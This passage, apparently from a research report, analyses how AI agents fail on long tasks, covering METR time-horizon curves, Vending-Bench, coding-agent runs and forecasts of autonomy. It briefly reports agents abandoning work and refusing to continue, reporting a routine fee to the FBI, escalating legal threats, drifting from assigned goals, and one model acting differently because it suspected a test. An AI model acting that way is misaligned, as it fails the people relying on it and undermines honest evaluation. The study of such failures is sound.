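| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.45 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.29 |
| 3 hours | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.19 |
| 10 hours | 37% | 0.005% | 18% | 0.10 |

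The apparent hazard falls from 0.45 in the first hour to 0.29 in the second, even though no run gets safer. It falls because riskier tasks supply 29% of the successes at one hour but only 14% at two hours, so the curve increasingly reflects the safer tasks.

This simple mixture also reproduces the main features of the real curves. Its 50% horizon is 1.8 hours and its 80% horizon is about a quarter of that, the same ratio as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At ten times the 50% horizon, its success rate is 8%, close to both METR's curve and the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

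Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that a suitable mixture of constant hazards would produce exactly any logistic curve of METR's kind with a β of 1 or less. This applies whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but let the hazard differ between tasks. A Weibull fit to the results had a k of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's figures for leading agents.

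The same curve could also come from tasks in which the hazard rises. In Zhao's model, each task has its own level of risk, but the hazard changes with length in the same way for all of them. Under that model, the k that Hamilton measured across tasks is a lower limit for the k within each task, so a measured k of 0.6 is compatible with a within-task k of 0.6, 1 or 2. A steep enough curve can rule out a falling hazard within tasks, but no curve of either kind can rule out a rising one.

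Errors in the human times also create a mixture. If METR records a task as one hour long when it really takes three, the agent faces three hours of risk in one recorded hour. In a March 2026 research note, METR's Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Errors of this size would make the hazard appear to fall with recorded length even if the hazard per true hour were the same for every task.

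### What happens when an agent repeats a task

METR's repeated runs show directly that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result six times in a row.

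Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task several times, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases. METR's curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Success therefore depends much more on the particular task than a single curve based on length allows.

This is a problem for the simplest compounding account, in which all tasks of the same length carry the same risk and chance decides which runs fail. An agent that fails the same two-hour task every time may lack a skill or knowledge the task needs, or it may make small errors so often on that kind of work that every run fails. We can't tell from the repeated results alone whether those failures begin early or late.

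Zhao used them to test whether the hazard changes within a task. Suppose each task has a constant hazard. Two runs of a one-hour task then face the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. In the mixture above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 48% of the time, which is also the success rate for a single run at two hours. If the hazard fell within each task, the matching single task would be more than twice as long. If it rose, the matching task would be less than twice as long. For a shape of k, the ratio between the lengths is

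2^(1/k)

Zhao found no model with a ratio reliably above 2, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that the hazard falls. The estimates for leading models were usually below 2. GPT-5's ratio was about 1.4 on the 228-task suite, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.7. On the older, 170-task version of the suite, all five leading models had intervals entirely below 2, even when Zhao compared only runs that started at different times.

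If errors compounded and made later stages riskier, we would expect a ratio below 2, but there are other explanations. Task difficulty may grow faster than the time people need, or human time may be a poor guide to difficulty. In the extreme case, where an agent either always or never solves each task, a second run adds no risk and the ratio falls to 1. GPT-5's results near its horizon partly fit this pattern.

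The finding also depends on the human completion times. When Zhao used only tasks in the newer suite that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below 2. The ratio will also come out too low if something else makes runs agree, such as a fault in the shared testing equipment. Interpreting the ratio as a change during a run requires assuming that a two-hour task resembles a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data can't test that assumption because they never include the same task at two lengths. Zhao recommends experiments that do, with repeated runs at each length.

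On this evidence, Hamilton's result describes well how success varies across METR's tasks, but it does not establish that agents become less likely to fail as they work. It therefore gives little support to the front-loaded account's claim about what happens during a run. The mix of easy and hard tasks still matters for predicting success. If some very long tasks are easy for an agent, for whatever reason, it will complete more of them than a constant hazard rate would suggest.

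### Human time as a measure of difficulty

In METR's formula, each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They used item-response theory, the method examiners use to place questions and students on a common scale, to estimate each task's difficulty from which AI systems solved it.

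Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose almost linearly with task length elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's approach on all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the new curves were nearly the same as METR's.

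The flat stretch is another reason not to read the curve as the history of a run, because the risk of failure would then almost disappear after the second minute and return after the thirtieth. More likely, the tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI systems, even though some take people much longer.

*BRIDGE* (2026), a separate analysis of METR's tasks, found that a straight line explained 81% of the variation in difficulty. Both results can be true, since a line can fit well over lengths from seconds to a day and still miss a flat stretch in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for longer tasks. METR's latest update, from November 2026, adds tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

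### How much the estimates depend on the analysis

Even the 50% horizon, which is easier to estimate than the extremes, depends on the choice of curve. In the March note, METR tried about ten alternatives, including the Weibull. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Much of this comes from failures on very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success there, so even a few failures flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only add successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

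The same problem affects estimates of how fast the hazard falls. An occasional careless failure on a one-minute task makes the curve shallower, which looks like a falling hazard. When METR tested the alternatives on groups of tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull and most of the logistic versions performed about equally well. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model. There is apparently too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model reliably, so differences between models in Hamilton's k may also be unreliable.

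Uncertainty about the human times affects horizon estimates in both directions. The longest of a set of noisy time estimates tend to be too long, which inflates the horizons of the best agents. METR estimated this effect by adding more noise to the times and extrapolating back to zero noise, which lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. For leading models in general, METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

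METR also leaves out people who failed, even though a failed six-hour attempt suggests that the task may take longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend, a doubling about every 196 days in METR (2026)'s fit to models since 2019, is therefore more certain than any single horizon.

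The choice of tasks may matter most. Excluding the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few long ones. METR found no sign that it had memorized them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that model.

Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length are especially important for the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated two versions of this horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes for tasks chosen at random from those of a given length, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. METR's own figure was 15 minutes.

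METR's Thomas Kwa and Alexander Barry replied that their curve already reflects the mixture, since it is fitted to all the tasks together. Barry agreed that randomly chosen tasks are the right basis, but had built a similar model in which recent systems' 80% horizons were about twice METR's estimates. Barry suspected that including tasks without measured human times had led Moss to overestimate how much tasks differ. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times at that point, so the human times were least certain for the longest tasks, where the curves' predictions for agents differ most.

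## Where failures fall in records of long agent runs

The analyses of METR's success curves use only whether each run passed or failed. To see when agents go wrong, researchers read the records of individual runs, which list every message and action in order. The mistake that decides the outcome can come hundreds of steps before the failure becomes visible.

### A simulated vending machine business

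In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It found wholesalers with a search engine, ordered goods by email, and told a second agent to restock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each of these tasks is simple. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and usually used about 25 million tokens, but it ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could keep notes. Each model did five runs, and one person did a single five-hour run.

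| | Average final net worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a single sale, while the fifth did well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold 1,560 items in an average run and none in its worst. Many failures therefore came early, as the front-loaded account's running claim predicts. But agents that got through the first weeks could still fail. Every model on average stopped selling before its run ended, and o3-mini spent long periods doing little but waiting for the next day.

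Breakdowns usually began when the agent wrongly assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's email. It asked the second agent to stock them, and the second agent reported an error because the delivery came later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead concluded that the business was failing. It announced the closure at message 245 of 1,076, less than a quarter of the way through the record. At message 359 it reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime, and soon afterwards it refused to continue. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent made the same mistake about a delivery. Later, for about 1,300 messages, it typed its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect.

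Few runs recovered. In one that did, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, and it started selling again. By comparison, the average wait in the earlier two-state example, with a 10% chance of recovery at each step, would be ten steps. Nothing in the simulation prevented a quick recovery, but the agents rarely checked their mistaken assumption. Self-conditioning may have made this worse, since the agent's visible history was filling up with its own complaints.

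### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its 30,000-token window filled. The correlation across nine models was 0.17, and they concluded that long inputs alone could not explain the breakdowns.

That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 on average, but its window did not fill until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.8. Even the higher figure doesn't show that full windows caused the failures, because a model that sends more messages per simulated day takes fewer days both to fill its window and to stop selling.

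Results for individual models provide better evidence, and they show that forgetting cannot explain all the breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. Forgetting may explain some breakdowns, since three Gemini models stopped selling within a week after their earliest messages began to drop out of the window.

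### A full simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the business harder and the run longer. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds, but the agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. A run covers a year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. This is unusually long for a test of agents. A conference slide published by AI Engineer (2026) listed 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and for a version in which agents compete with one another, and 175 or fewer for every other benchmark it included.

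According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no sign of getting worse. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, with a margin of $1,074, or 7%. If one run had ended with nothing, the margin would have been at least 25% of the average, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. So the sudden collapses of 2025 do not appear in these runs.

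Later results show that newer models do not always earn more. In Andon Labs' September comparison, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235 over six runs each. The older Claude Opus 5 had made $11,182. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484 and Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth with $9,628, according to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 suspected it was being tested, placed only small orders, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods.

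Fable 5.2 still ended the year with about 19 times its starting money. The ranking of leading models now seems to depend more on how well they buy and bargain than on whether they can keep going. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times the leading score, though the figure does not come from a person's actual run.

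### Coding agents that lose a correct fix

Unlike running a vending business, a coding task often has a single right course of action to compare a run with, because the project's developers have already fixed the bug. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the developers' fixes with 16,758 runs by coding agents, across seven models and three harnesses. For the five stronger models on two of the harnesses, the agent edited the right functions but left incorrect code in them in 60% to 69% of failed runs.

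Kim and colleagues sorted 914 failures of this kind, all from one harness, SWE-Agent, working on bugs in Python projects. They classed about 40% as coherence collapse, in which the agent reaches the right code and then loses its progress. In 29% of the 914 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived. In another 11%, it wrote code that resembled the correct fix and later overwrote or damaged it.

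In five runs, the agent wrote a fix identical to the developers' and then destroyed it. Kim and colleagues took these fixes from the records and submitted them, and all five passed the tests. These failures therefore came late, after the agent had already completed the task.

Coherence collapse made up 22% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 64% in the longest. Nearly all of the increase came from the repeated edits that didn't survive, which makes it weaker evidence for compounding. A struggling agent keeps editing, so the struggle may cause the run's length rather than result from it. An agent also needs a certain number of steps to make three edits.

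Among the failed runs that Kim and colleagues sorted, the share that lost a nearly correct fix was the same at every length. If each step carried the same risk of ruining good code, longer runs should lose it more often, unless they also find it later. The loss may instead depend on a few decisions, such as whether to keep editing after a fix works. The percentages can't settle the question because they leave out successful runs and so don't measure the risk at each step.

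### Signs of trouble near the end

In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for runs in which a coding agent notes a problem while reasoning, then proceeds without resolving it. In one task, the agent had to work out which variables in a data set influence which others, given that nothing influences the variable U. Its analysis produced two links pointing into U. The agent noted the contradiction but reversed the two links without investigating what had gone wrong in the analysis, and the run failed.

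Pandya and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find such passages in 44 runs by a Qwen model on command-line tasks. Claude flagged 16 runs, of which 15 failed. Of the other 28, 13 failed. In the failed runs with a flag, the median first flag came 84% of the way through, with about nine reasoning steps left. If flags were spread evenly over a run, the median first flag would come no later than the middle, so these passages cluster near the end.

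The method predicts failure only slightly better than counting words such as "however" and "wait". Of the 16 runs with the most such words, 14 failed. Among 43 runs by a second model, Gemma4-31B, flagged runs failed 75% of the time and the others 55%, a gap that could be due to chance. Thirteen of those 43 runs contained no written reasoning. The late timing did recur, with a median of 83%.

The decisive mistake can come well before the step that gets flagged. An agent may choose the wrong method at the start and notice the contradiction only when the results come in. Researchers could find the decisive mistake by saving the state of the computer after every action and restarting the agent many times from each point. Suppose 60% of restarts succeed from the state after action 40, but only 5% from the state after action 41. Then action 41 was the decisive mistake, even if the agent noticed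 nothing until action 200. None of these studies did this systematically.

### Early assumptions in a search for hidden rules

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents three games with hidden rules to discover. In one, the agent moves around a grid and works out how each of five letters affects its score and energy. In another, it enters sequences of letters and infers the five rules that transform them. In the third, it breeds alien organisms with unfamiliar genetics in a laboratory. The agent submits its conclusions only once, at the end, so it gets no earlier warning that a theory is wrong.

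The standard runs averaged more than 60 tool calls. Runs of more than 400 calls occurred only in the heaviest setting, where Luo and colleagues tested only GLM-4.5. Human participants averaged 26.5 points and the best model 14.3. But the models all date from 2025 or earlier, so today's agents might do much better.

Luo and colleagues attribute many failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent settles on an early assumption or habit and doesn't reconsider it. Their evidence is that the model's uncertainty about its next word falls during a run. This evidence is indirect, because uncertainty would also fall if the model were repeating routine actions or had correctly understood the game. If they are right, the decisive failure happens early and the rest of the run only adds to the damage.

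They also tested length directly by varying the number of hidden rules in the grid game. GLM-4.5's score fell from 34% of the available points with one rule to 5.6% with five, and they concluded that length was probably the main obstacle. Each rule was worth 20 points, and converting the percentages back into points suggests a different reading.

| Hidden rules | Share of available points | Points earned | Tool calls |
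|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 6.9 | 46 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 5.6 | 70 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 5.6 | 84 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 5.6 | 87 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 5.6 | 88 |

As the number of rules rose from two to five, the agent's score stayed at 5.6 points, less than a third of the points available for one rule. Its percentage fell because more points were available, not because it got worse at what it could already do. It also had difficulty with a single rule, so these steps were not easy, unlike those in the running-total test.

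More steps didn't reliably help either. When Luo and colleagues raised the number of steps GLM-4.5 had to take, its score in the grid game peaked at 125 steps and fell slightly at 150. In the genetics game, it scored best at 25 steps, the lowest setting. Agents that could decide when to stop sometimes stopped too soon. When Qwen3-235B had that choice in the sequence game, its tool calls fell from about 99 to 25 and its score dropped by 6.4 points.

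### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. All the models drifted to some degree, though the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from the context as it got longer, which would make drift more likely late in a run.

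In two similar runs from the vending records, one wrong belief near the start set off a gradual change in the agent's goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It then wrote to the supplier every day, shortened its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second, and stopped trying to sell anything. In the other run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new site, when the real problem was that it did not know how to stock the machine.

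### Research tasks at OpenAI

Companies' reports on their own use of agents cover more realistic work but give less detail about individual runs. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they did so 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. Success also varied by type of work, from 25% for writing the code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

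That spread suggests that length in human hours alone is a poor guide to whether an agent will fail. Someone watching a training run may spend hours on it and make few decisions, while code for serving models requires many parts to work together. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and may have chosen differently in October than in March. The percentages don't show when in a run the agents failed, and OpenAI's figures on how often people stepped in don't show how many of the successful tasks would have failed without that help.

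### Rewriting half a million lines

Some of the largest pieces of work by agents in 2026 were rewrites of existing software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust from another programming language. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of that work with AI agents and the support of a team, and estimated the AI bill at about $120,000.

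It is much more likely that the agents made many mistakes and then corrected them than that they wrote every line correctly the first time. LeCun's formula makes such projects look impossible because, if every line had to be right the first time, an even chance of writing 535,000 correct lines would require an error rate of about one in 770,000 lines. If one line in a hundred contained an error, there would be 5,350 errors. Checks that caught 99% of them would leave about 54, and engineers can repair most such errors later.

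Different checks catch different mistakes. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language and identifies the faulty line, so the agent can fix the error before building on it. Tests catch valid code that does the wrong thing by comparing the program's results with the expected ones. Version control keeps earlier states of the project, which makes even a destructive edit reversible. A supervising engineer can notice that the whole approach is wrong and restart the work.

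Each of these lets the agent recover from an error that might otherwise have been permanent, provided the agent responds to it properly. The vending agents also received an error message when their goods had not arrived, but it did not include the reason, and they drew the wrong conclusion. A compiler's message is usually much more specific. The agents in UltraHorizon got no verdict until the end.

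Rewrites suit this kind of checking unusually well. The old program defines what the new one should do, so developers can run both on the same input and compare the results. They can often also convert one file or component at a time, and to that extent a rewrite resembles METR's example of a thousand separate one-hour problems more than a single thousand-hour task. Developers designing a new product have no old program to compare against or convert piece by piece.

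The two projects show that agents can complete work on this scale with supervision. They do not show how often such projects succeed, because people are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked. The two successes could have come from two attempts or two hundred. An engineer may also have discarded several bad starts within a successful project. Measuring a success rate would require listing projects before anyone knew the results and counting every abandoned attempt.

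### How much belongs to the model and how much to the harness?

Chen and colleagues call this one of the most important open measurement problems in research on long tasks. Existing studies usually vary either the model or the harness and hold the other fixed. Vending-Bench 2, for example, gives every model the same tools and rules. Andon Labs reports an average of $35 for Grok 4.3 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7, so a better model can greatly improve results with the same harness.

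Changing the harness can also change a model's results. In UltraHorizon, when GLM-4.5's history approached the limit of its context window, Luo and colleagues cleared everything except the instructions and had the agent reread its own notes. They report better results than with the ordinary harness, though only for this one model.

Kim and colleagues varied both the model and the harness, and found that the harness affects where a model fails. With SWE-Agent, two thirds of Qwen3-Coder-480B's failed runs reached the right functions but edited them incorrectly. With a harness that offered only a command line, the most common failure, at 40%, was opening the right files but not inspecting enough of the right functions. For another model, Qwen3-235B, SWE-Agent's command for submitting finished work succeeded only 26.5% of the time, so that model's results with SWE-Agent partly reflect how well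 it handles one command. The three harnesses also had different default limits on run length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

A better experiment would run an older and a newer model, each in both a simple and a full harness, with the same budget and the same tasks at several lengths. Suppose it produced these 50% time horizons.

| | Simple harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
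| Older model | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Newer model | 3 hours | 12 hours |

Here the full harness doubles the older model's horizon but quadruples the newer one's, perhaps because the newer model makes better use of test results and notes. The total gain is twelvefold. The newer model alone would triple the horizon and the full harness alone would double it, so independent effects would give only a sixfold gain. The remaining factor of two comes from combining them, so the twelve hours can't be split into fixed shares for the model and the harness.

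The experimenters could then remove one part of the harness at a time, such as the tests, the notes or the saved versions, and compare success at each length. If removing the tests lowers success by about the same amount on short and long tasks, the tests mainly help with difficult steps. If it lowers success much more on long tasks, the tests are stopping errors from accumulating. Adding human supervision as a separate condition would show how much a project like the Bun rewrite depends on the engineer.

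## What each account implies for forecasts of agent autonomy

Most forecasts of how long AI agents will be able to work alone extrapolate from the past growth of METR's 50% time horizon. Both accounts can explain that growth, but they lead to different forecasts of whether it will speed up or slow down, and of how soon agents will be reliable enough to leave unsupervised.

### How fast measured horizons have grown

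*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new suite and 165 on the old one. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days on the new suite and 109 on the old one.

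Part of that difference came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human completion times barely affect the doubling time, so the choice of tasks may matter more for the trend.

By May 2026 the leading models were too capable for this suite to measure well. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

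Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, with much longer tasks, on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year. At that pace, the interval for Claude Mythos Preview covers almost ten months of progress.

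The update also tested judgment, with weaker results. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring an argument doesn't take long, so neither account of length explains that result. Reinforcement learning may have helped less here, because it works best where software can check the answer.

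### Why steady growth fits both accounts

Under the compounding account, exponential growth only requires developers to keep halving the error rate per step at regular intervals. To match the November pace, they would have to cut it by about 90% every year.

The front-loaded account can produce the same trend. Suppose success depends on a few key decisions, and longer tasks tend to include harder ones. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the odds of success is

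β × (ln h − ln t)

where h is the 50% horizon and t the task length. If better decision-making adds the same amount to this quantity every month, h grows exponentially. The formula contains nothing about when in a run the failures happen.

The two accounts also make similar predictions for a single task. If an agent now completes a task half of the time, a constant hazard rate gives success rates of 71%, 84% and 92% after one, two and three doublings of the agent's horizon. METR's formula with β equal to 1 gives 67%, 80% and 89%. Telling the two accounts apart would take many tasks of accurately known length.

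METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. The compounding account predicts this, because a lower error rate stretches the success curve without changing its shape. But the two horizons would also grow at the same rate if the mix of easy and hard tasks were similar at every length.

Steady growth in time horizons can also hide changes in the pace of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is roughly flat for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's leading models crossed that range between GPT-4, with a time horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of about an hour, so some of those doublings were probably easier than later ones. Growth did not slow once models passed half an hour, so the underlying rate of improvement may have increased.

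### Does training cost rise with task length?

In 2020, Cotra wrote a draft report that forecast transformative AI by comparing the computation needed to train a model with several biological quantities, such as the computation done by a human brain. One important input was the "effective horizon length". This is how much experience a model must process, on average, to tell whether a change to it has made its performance better or worse. Training cost is then roughly

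computation per second of experience × effective horizon length × number of samples

A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, so its effective horizon is short. If an agent works for 40 hours and gets feedback only at the end, its effective horizon could be that long. With the same number of samples, training it would take 2,400 times as much compute as training with feedback every minute. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years, so the choice greatly affected the estimated compute.

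The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. Rewards for intermediate results shorten it, as do skills the model has already learned from short examples. The front-loaded account's claim about training therefore implies that the effective horizon stays short even as tasks get longer. The training experiments only partly support this, since agents usually needed some practice on long tasks.

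The growth in measured horizons gives some indication of how the training computation required rises with length. If it rose in proportion to length and methods did not improve, tenfold annual growth in horizons would require tenfold annual growth in training computation. Historically, training computation has grown only three- to fourfold a year, so either the computation required rises less than in proportion to length, or better methods have made up the difference.

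A third possibility is that developers have been expanding a cheap part of training, which they can't do indefinitely. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 5% of a company's training budget. Increasing that spending tenfold raises the total by 45%. If it already takes half of the budget, the same increase raises the total by 450%. A forecaster who thinks long-task training is expensive could therefore accept the rapid growth of recent years and still expect a slowdown.

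Long tasks are also expensive to run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Reinforcement learning multiplies the cost of a long run because the model has to attempt each task several times.

### Do later doublings get easier?

Some forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress, allow horizons to grow faster than exponentially. In such a model, later doublings take less progress than earlier ones, a possibility Lifland and Jurkovic considered. Such a model is close to the training claim because it assumes that an agent has less and less left to learn as tasks get longer.

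A small change in the difficulty of each doubling makes a large difference in the long run. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for all later doublings is then finite:

3.6 / 0.10 = 36 months

After three years the horizon would be infinite, so length would no longer limit the agent. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and uses a 2,000-hour work year.

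| Time for each doubling | Months to one work year | Months to 100 work years |
|---|---|---|
| Each 10% shorter than the last | 16 | 26 |
| Always 3.6 months | 20 | 44 |
| Each 10% longer than the last | 26 | 80 |

The three assumptions are hard to tell apart at first. Under them, the first three doublings take a total of 9.8, 10.8 and 11.9 months, respectively, and the uncertainty in a single horizon estimate is much larger than those differences. In the March 2025 data, an exponential fit much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth has sped up since then, but the pace reported in November 2026 was no faster than METR's estimate for models released since 2024. This suggests a one-time speedup more than steadily shortening doubling times, although the estimates use different tasks.

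The compounding account allows faster-than-exponential growth because only unrepaired errors limit a long run. Raising the share of errors that the agent repairs from 50% to 60% multiplies the reachable length by 1.25, and the next three ten-point increases multiply it by larger factors of 1.33, 1.5 and 2. Growth would slow again once most of the remaining errors were ones that no later step could undo.

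Cotra gave another reason to expect later doublings to get easier. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on the one before. A month of software work is easier to divide, and a project that takes years almost always consists of smaller pieces. If long projects could always be fully divided this way, agents that could consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others doing it.

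Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because people on a large project rely on an understanding of the whole that they never write down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, rather than how long one person would.

Whether a project can be divided in this way also depends on what happens when a piece fails. Suppose a 1,000-hour project is divided into 25 tasks of 40 hours, and an agent has an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt at a task. If nobody checks the work, the chance that all 25 pieces are right is about one in 34 million. If a check catches 98% of failures and the agent retries whenever its work is rejected, it needs about 49 attempts in total, and the chance that every accepted piece is right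 rises to 61%.

But attempts are far from independent. If the agent failed every attempt at a third of pieces like these, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks near its horizon, the chance that it could complete all 25 would be about 0.004%, however often it retried. The manager would have to find smaller pieces or give some to another model or a person. Splitting a project helps most when the pieces are well within the agent's ability and someone can verify them.

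### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts for 2025 that assumed very fast growth were mostly too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without a very large jump.

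*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress, included a faster-than-exponential curve that projected an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared this with GPT-5's 25 minutes and doubted that any model could close the gap that year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, but its 80% horizon was ordinary. This counts against that curve, but a curve that bends upward later would still fit.

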